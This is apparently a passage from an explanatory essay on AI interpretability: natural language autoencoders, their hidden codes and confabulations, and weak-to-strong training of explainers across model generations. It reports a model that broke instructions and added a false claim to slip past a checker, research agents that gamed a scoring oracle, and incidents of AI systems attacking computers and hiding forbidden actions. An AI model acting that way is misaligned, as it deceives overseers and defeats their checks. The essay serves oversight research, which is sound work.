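The loss does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. If the verbaliser always wrote "Monday" for texts about ships, the reconstructor could learn to produce an activation for ships from "Monday", and the score would be excellent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by changing the explanations before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This suggests that the information is mostly in the meaning of the words, not in their order or exact choice. But these tests would miss a code in which one meaning consistently stands for another, because "Monday" translated into French still means Monday. Comparing the explanation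 with the text would expose the code in the ships example, because the text doesn't mention Monday.

Codes seem possible in practice. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers began to write garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers think enough training could produce the same result in their current design, though they haven't seen it happen.

An explanation can also score well while leaving out what a developer most needs to know. Suppose, for illustration, that the subject is processing proofs, and that the topic of the proof accounts for 70% of the variation in its activations while the validity of the latest step accounts for 1%. If all the sources of variation are independent, an explanation that perfectly conveys only the topic scores 0.70, and one that also conveys the step's validity scores 0.71. Training therefore rewards including validity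 only a seventieth as much as including the topic, and the verbaliser has limited space. The rebuilding error weights information by how much it moves the activation, regardless of its importance for safety.

### Confabulation and its pattern

NLA explanations contain many confabulations, which are specific claims that sound plausible but are false. For the couplet about the carrot, one explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

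To measure the problem, the researchers ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, while claims about specific quotations or numbers were right only 24% of the time. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

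The false claims may persist because they help with rebuilding. An explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still identifies the text's subject as Korean history. When the researchers deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim hurt the rebuilding most, but deleting a related false claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

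True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. As an invented example, suppose that 24% of specific claims are true, and that a true claim recurs at a given neighbouring token half the time and a false one a fifth of the time. The probability that a recurring claim is true is then:

(0.24 × 0.5) / (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.2) ≈ 0.44

Recurrence at another token would raise this to about 0.66 if the two occurrences were independent. They probably aren't, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbaliser describes both, so it may repeat a mistake. The researchers therefore trust recurring themes more than single details and look for confirmation from other methods.

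All these measurements concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter most for safety are about the model's reasoning, and nobody knows how often those are false. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer a plausible motive from an activation that encodes only the situation. A simpler tool, such as an SAE, is less able to add information that the activation doesn't contain.

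Asking the explainer direct questions may make this worse. The researchers further trained some of their verbalisers as activation oracles, and their scores shifted by up to 10% when the wording of a question changed slightly. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, produced a made-up, unrelated reason about memorable brand names. An ordinary NLA explanation is generated without a question, so no wording can hint at an answer. A mention of Russian in such an explanation is therefore better evidence than a yes to the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

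### Information that may not fit into words

An explainer that is a copy of the subject may still be unable to describe everything the subject computes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence that a language model can report only a privileged set of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of processing runs automatically. An NLA's verbaliser receives the whole activation and is trained to convey as much of it as possible, so it may learn to describe some things that the subject could not report by itself, though how many is unknown.

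Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even when other techniques can detect it. An NLA also reads only one layer and one token at a time, so it can't describe how the model combines information across layers.

The compute required also limits the method. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each activation's explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Real audits often involve longer transcripts, so the auditor has to choose which parts to read.

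### The trade between capability and trust

An explainer copied from the subject starts out equally capable, but it may share any motive the subject has learned to hide. The reconstructor that an NLA uses to grade the explanations is also a copy, so it has the same blind spots and perhaps the same motives. Earlier research cited by Kim and colleagues has shown that language models can write misleading explanations that score well.

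Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser may be honest even when the subject is not, because training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. The verbaliser also receives a single activation instead of the whole conversation, which should make it harder to infer which answer would be convenient. The argument is weaker for information that accounts for little of the variation. In the proof example, omitting the invalid step lowers the reward by only 0.01, so training gives the verbaliser little incentive to mention it.

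NLAs have exposed some attempts to mislead. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, once used a macro against instructions and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. Its written reasoning didn't discuss this, but the NLA explanations quoted by The Decoder described the line as a trick to get past a checker. An NLA also exposed the planted motive in Haiku 3.5, which had been trained to conceal it. Both cases show that a copy can reveal something the subject leaves unsaid, but not how often it fails to, because unnoticed omissions go unreported.

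A developer might reduce the risk by starting the verbaliser from an earlier stage of the subject's training. Anthropic usually does this, using a copy from before the subject's reinforcement learning or early in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. Such a copy should have most of the subject's knowledge and similar coordinates, without most of the training in which a model might learn to deceive its graders. It offers less protection against a tendency from earlier training, like the one that began with the invented Oxford study.

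### What a weaker reader can still check

A person or an older model will usually have to read the explanations of a developer's newest model. In the audit, Sonnet 4.6 read explanations of Haiku 3.5, a weaker model. In the confabulation study, Haiku 4.5 checked claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6, a stronger model. The researchers found Haiku 4.5 generally reliable, with some mistakes. The task suited a weaker model because Haiku 4.5 had the original text and only had to compare the claims with it.

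Other checks require even less understanding. A program can count how often "Russian" appears before the answer begins, or check whether a steered model gives an odd number. A weaker model can translate an explanation into French to test for hidden codes. A person can search the training data for the fault that an explanation suggests, as the researchers did with the mismatched translations.

These checks fail when the reader can't tell what an explanation implies. Suppose an NLA for a strong mathematical model writes that a step "assumes the operators commute". A reader who knows some algebra can test this by constructing one proof in which they commute and one in which they don't, then comparing the activations, but a reader unfamiliar with the idea can't design that test. The verbaliser's training also doesn't reward explanations for being easy to follow, since only a copy of the subject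 reads them, and the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and by the end of the year such investigations had become a main purpose of its interpretability research. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its safety work concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

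Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitoring that inspects activations directly.

The other main reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. NLAs suit such investigations because the transcript already exists and investigators can choose a few important tokens. NLAs take too much compute to monitor training continuously, but SAEs and simpler detectors might take little enough.

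## Weak-to-strong training and passing explanations between model generations

A developer can explain the newest model's features with an older model that it trusts, or with a copy of the newest model, which can interpret them better. Training the copy on the older model's explanations might combine these advantages. The copy might learn what an explanation should contain and then write better ones than the older model.

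Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising models smarter than themselves. They used small language models in place of the people and larger models from the GPT-4 family as the students.

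### Measuring how much the student recovers

A small model first trains on correct labels for a task, and its accuracy on new examples is the weak performance. It then labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and the student trains on those labels. Another copy of the student trains on correct labels, which gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

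If the weak teacher is right 40% of the time, the student 46% and the ceiling model 60%, the PGR is (0.46 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.30. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Burns and colleagues expected students to outperform their teachers because a strong model has already learned most of what it needs. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether a piece of code does what the user asked for. The teacher's labels only have to pick out, from the many things the model already represents, the one the developer is asking about.

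Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margin varied a lot by task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost none with the smallest teachers. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

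The researchers also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods worked consistently in all three settings.

### The results of 2026

Anthropic had AI agents look for better weak-to-strong training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters, a student with 4 billion, and a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

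Several of the agents' methods combine the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's predictions. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives B an 80% chance. The weights are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for B, so the method gives B a probability of 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, and favors it over the teacher's answer.

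The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding, where the strong model's untrained guesses were much weaker. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The summary describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method. Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the model's own preferences, at least as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

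The PGR of 0.97 also depended on extensive feedback. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting score. Some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best. On the mathematics data, one agent ignored the teacher and always chose the most common answer, which was often right. Anthropic disqualified the entries it identified as cheating, but even honest agents chose between methods using scores based on the correct labels.

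*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, June 2026) focuses on choosing which weak labels to use. The trust function is a small network that reads the weak teacher's activations and estimates the probability that the teacher's answer is correct. The researchers train it on a dataset with known answers, apply it to a different dataset, and then train the student only on the labels it rates highest.

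In one test on general-knowledge questions, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters was right 52.6% of the time. The student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% after training on the trusted ones, and 87.0% after training on correct labels. The researchers report such results as a "recovery" of about 100%, but they measure improvement from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR measures it from the teacher's accuracy. The student's PGR would have been (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78 before any training.

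The method also worked with a teacher that was usually wrong. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters got about 4% right. Larger students trained on its most trusted solutions to other problems recovered 91–92% of the improvement that correct labels gave, although 31% of the trusted labels were wrong. On chess puzzles, students from the Qwen3 family nearly matched or beat training on correct labels, but the two larger students from another family, OLMo 2, recovered only 76–78% of the improvement.

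A trust function transferred well between datasets with the same format, such as two sets of multiple-choice questions, but did worse when transferred to a different kind of task, such as from multiple choice to chess. A trust function trained on general-knowledge questions would therefore probably do poorly at judging explanations of features, and a developer would need some features with known explanations to train a new one.

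### Applying the method to explanations

A developer could adapt weak-to-strong training to the features of a strong subject model in four steps:

1. The weak explainer reads passages that activate each feature and writes a label for it.
2. The developer discards the labels that seem least reliable.
3. A copy of the subject trains to write the label from the feature's direction, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues.
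4. The trained copy explains features that were not in its training data, and a scorer grades these explanations alongside the weak explainer's own labels for the same features.

The copy has an advantage over the weak explainer because it receives the direction itself and already uses that direction in its own computation. For example, a feature might represent an invalid step in a proof. The weak explainer sees a set of algebra proofs and writes "algebra proofs". The copy has learned how directions correspond to words from thousands of other labels, including "arithmetic mistakes" and "geometry proofs". It might combine these and write "mistakes in algebra proofs", even though no label in its training data contained that phrase.

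The method is less promising for explaining features than for answering science questions. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had probably seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining, which would make the right behaviour easier to bring out. But a language model has never read a description of what direction 4,812 in its own layer 12 stands for. A copy that hasn't been trained to explain features is poor at reading its own, so methods that rely on the student's predictions before that training, like the Bayesian one, would have little useful information to draw on.

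An experiment with image models suggests that this difficulty need not prevent weak-to-strong training from working. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to label pictures for a newer student model already trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, while the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, giving a PGR of about 0.42. The student had learned to distinguish the categories before it received any labels. A copy of a subject model likewise already has the features to be explained. However, AlexNet had been trained on every category in the test, while a weak explainer may lack some of the subject's concepts.

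### A student that beat its labels

Li and colleagues have come closest to running this experiment. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on labels from Neuronpedia, then graded both the copies' explanations and Neuronpedia's labels on features held back from training. They graded with a simulator, a scorer that predicts activations token by token.

| Source of the explanation | Simulation score × 100 |
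|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, small set of added weights trained | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 45.1 |
| Neuronpedia's labels | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 |

The best explainer scored 2.3 points higher than the labels for the same features. Each score has a standard error of 0.8, so the difference is about twice its standard error if the two errors are independent. The errors probably are not independent, because both scores concern the same features, and a paired comparison would be more precise.

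One feature shows how a student can improve on its labels. It is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia's label describes it as technical terms related to computation. The trained explainer correctly wrote that it responds to phrases indicating comparison or contrast. The judge that compared explanations with the labels gave this explanation the lowest possible score.

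This result is encouraging but does not yet demonstrate weak-to-strong generalization. Li and colleagues also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it learned to predict activations from that style of label. An explainer trained on the same labels will tend to use their most common phrases, which the simulator handles best. Some of the 2.3 points may therefore come from familiar wording. Training the simulator on a different set of labels, or testing on new texts that a model writes from each explanation, would help separate the effect of wording from that of accuracy.

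The experiment also lacked a weak teacher, since nothing suggests that the model behind Neuronpedia's labels was less capable than Llama 3.1 8B. The student may have beaten the labels only because it averaged out a capable labeller's careless mistakes. A test of weak-to-strong training would need labels from an explainer that fails on some of the subject's features because it doesn't understand them.

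We also can't calculate a PGR from this result, because nobody knows what perfect explanations of these features would score. The explainer has recovered 62% of the gap (2.3 / 3.7) if that score is 47, but only 6% (2.3 / 36.7) if it is 80.

### Errors that the student can copy

How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes, as well as the number. Suppose a weak explainer labels many features for invalid steps in different kinds of proof, and gets 40% of them right. If its mistakes are split evenly among six wrong labels, each wrong label appears on 10% of the features. A student that learns these proportions and always writes the most likely label will be right every time. If the explainer instead labels the other 60% "proofs", the same student will write "proofs" every time and always be wrong, even though the explainer's labels are just as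 accurate as before.

Weak explainers probably make mistakes of the second kind more often, because they fall back on the same broad pattern for every feature of that type. Discarding low-scoring labels may not help if the scorer has the same weakness.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out the mathematics for a simple kind of student, one whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student is able to represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that it can't represent, which it filters out. For squared error and the simplest version of such a student:

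student's error = A + inherited error

improvement over the teacher = filtered error − A

A is the error the student would still make after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and A is 1. If the student filters out 4 of the 5, its error is 1 + 1 = 2, much lower than the teacher's. If it filters out only 0.5, its error is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, which is higher than the teacher's, and it could have beaten the teacher only by training on correct labels.

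Fine-tuned language models are not linear students, so the formula can't predict how well a copy of a subject model would do. But it suggests that a more capable student may be able to represent more of its teacher's mistakes as well as more of the truth.

The 2023 experiments were more reassuring on this point, because larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though all were trained to reproduce the teachers' labels. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last. Their students had no particular practice in imitating small language models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people say. A new model trained on a lot of text by older models may have the same problem, since it may have learned how an older model typically describes things, including the mistakes it makes.

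Longer training can also make a student worse. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) derived a similar pattern for small neural networks. Given plenty of data, these networks first correct the weak labels but can later get worse with overtraining. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but Burns and colleagues could find that point only by checking against correct answers. A developer who trains a copy on weak explanations has no complete set of correct answers to check against.

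### Concepts missing from every label

If a weak explainer confuses two types of organic reaction, none of its labels will include the distinction. A student trained on those labels may represent the distinction internally, but its training won't reward it for describing it, and it may learn to leave such details out of its explanations.

In a mathematical model based on linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that what the teacher can't represent limits the student's performance. To match its teacher, the student has to discard information it could have learned. More labels from the same teacher don't raise this limit.

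Even perfect labels for easy features may not teach a model to explain hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to only easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well overall. Nobody has tested whether explaining features is more like the chess puzzles or the language tasks. A developer could test this by training a copy of the subject model on correct labels for everyday features, then testing it on specialist ones.

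Choosing the most reliable labels could make the shortage worse. In the chess experiments, the trust function tended to select easier puzzles, which makes sense because the weak teacher was more often right about them. The same function applied to explanations would keep the labels for pronouns and days of the week and discard most of those for organic reactions. The student would then train on more accurate labels but even fewer specialist concepts.

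In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model first predicts whether it can answer a question correctly. If it predicts that it can, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak teacher's. A copy of the subject could similarly write its own labels for features that it understands and the weak explainer doesn't. However, the subject would then be explaining features that the trusted model can't check.

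### Without a known ceiling

Calculating PGR requires a ceiling, which is the performance of a model trained on correct labels. Researchers have such labels for science questions and chess puzzles, and withhold them from the student to simulate not having them. They have no correct labels for the features of a new frontier model, so they cannot calculate the ceiling or the share of the gap that a student has recovered.

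Li and Cai prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the teacher's labels and the student's answers alone whether training has helped, even if the student is linear and unlabelled data is unlimited. They construct two situations that look identical to anyone without correct labels. After training on a certain teacher's labels, the student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Any rule for deciding whether the training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

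But they also show that a fairly small number of correct labels can settle such questions. For example, choosing how to combine k weak teachers depends on at most k − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. The same may hold roughly for explanations, in which case experts would need to check only a sample of features.

The size of that sample determines how much it can prove. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a standard bound for the share of wrong labels. If r is the share of errors in a random sample of n checked labels, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most:

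r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose experts check 200 explanations and find 5% of them wrong. With 95% confidence, the upper bound on the true share of errors is 5% + 8.7%, or about 14%. If they check 2,000 and again find 5% wrong, the upper bound falls to about 8%. It covers only explanations that the experts can judge, so planted features would have to substitute for the rest.

Without a ceiling, a developer may be tempted to use the simulation or detection score as the training target. Anthropic's automated researchers found several ways to raise their score without learning anything from the weak labels, and Wen and colleagues write that they themselves had not predicted any of these tricks. A student trained to raise its score could find similar shortcuts, such as broad phrases that are easy for the scorer to apply.

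### One generation at a time

Students in the chess experiments learned more from teachers close to their own level, so a developer could use a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, instead of having one model explain a much more capable one. Model 1 labels the features of model 2. A copy of model 2 trains on those labels, learns to explain its own features, and then labels the features of model 3, and so on up to the newest model. Schut and colleagues similarly chose chess players who were strong enough that AlphaZero's concepts were only just beyond them.

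Burns and colleagues tested what they call bootstrapping, putting two models of intermediate size between the weakest teacher and the final student. It improved results on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little on language tasks in preliminary experiments, and it didn't help at all on reward modelling. Small steps seem to help mainly where a large gap between teacher and student causes the problem.

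In later chess experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues started with a teacher of 0.6 billion parameters and used each student to teach the next, larger one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Student | All weak labels, one step | All weak labels, chain | Trusted labels, one step | Trusted labels, chain | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
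| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 48.2 | 40.0 |

(The columns headed "all weak labels" used a random selection, so that every student trained on the same number of puzzles.)

With trusted labels, the chain raised the largest student's result by 4.1 points over a single step from the smallest teacher, compared with a gain of one point with randomly chosen labels. The improvement over training on correct labels comes mostly from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the 14-billion-parameter student, trained in a single step, still solved 43.6%.

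Gains as well as losses can therefore accumulate along a chain, but this chain relied on known solutions that a chain of explainers would lack. The researchers chose chess because it offered enough puzzles with known solutions to train the trust functions and the students over several steps. A trust function takes its teacher's activations as input, so each new teacher needs a new trust function. Features have no similar supply of known explanations, and experts would have to produce new ones for every generation.

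Without such corrections, small losses add up. If each handover preserves 95% of the concepts that the previous model could explain correctly, the share that survives after n steps is:

share kept = 0.95ⁿ

If each step preserves 95% of the concepts, about 77% survive five steps. At 90% per step, 59% would survive, and at 99%, 95% would. A single large step that preserves 60% does as well as five steps that each preserve just over 90%.

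The calculation assumes that each step loses a random 5%. If every generation fails on the same difficult concepts, the total loss stays close to 5%. But the formula leaves out concepts that first appear in a later model. No earlier explainer could have passed these on, and they may be the ones a developer most wants to understand.

Developers can also easily overestimate how much each step preserves. If a developer tests 200 features at every step and finds that the new explainer gets 95% of them right, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%. Over five steps, that range compounds to between 66% and 90%.

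A chain also requires the developer to trust every model in it, and smaller steps mean more models to trust. The developer may trust model 1, but model 4 labels model 5's features. If model 3 has learned to hide something, it can omit that information from its labels for model 4, and model 4's copy then learns to omit it too.

A developer would therefore have to repeat several checks at every step:

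- **Known answers.** Researchers plant new features in the new model, including some for concepts that its predecessor lacked. Old test features can't reveal a failure on new concepts.
- **Expert samples.** Experts check a fresh random sample of labels before the next copy trains on them, since a mistake found later will already have spread.
- **The scorer.** Researchers measure again whether the scorer can apply explanations that involve the new model's concepts.
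- **Interventions.** Researchers repeat the intervention tests on the new model's features.
- **The original concepts.** The newest explainer also describes a fixed set of concepts that model 1 could explain. If it gets only 77% of them right, the developer will notice a gradual loss that looked acceptable at every single step.

Model 1 can help with the last check even when it is much less capable than the newest model, because it only has to compare new descriptions with ones that people verified at the start.
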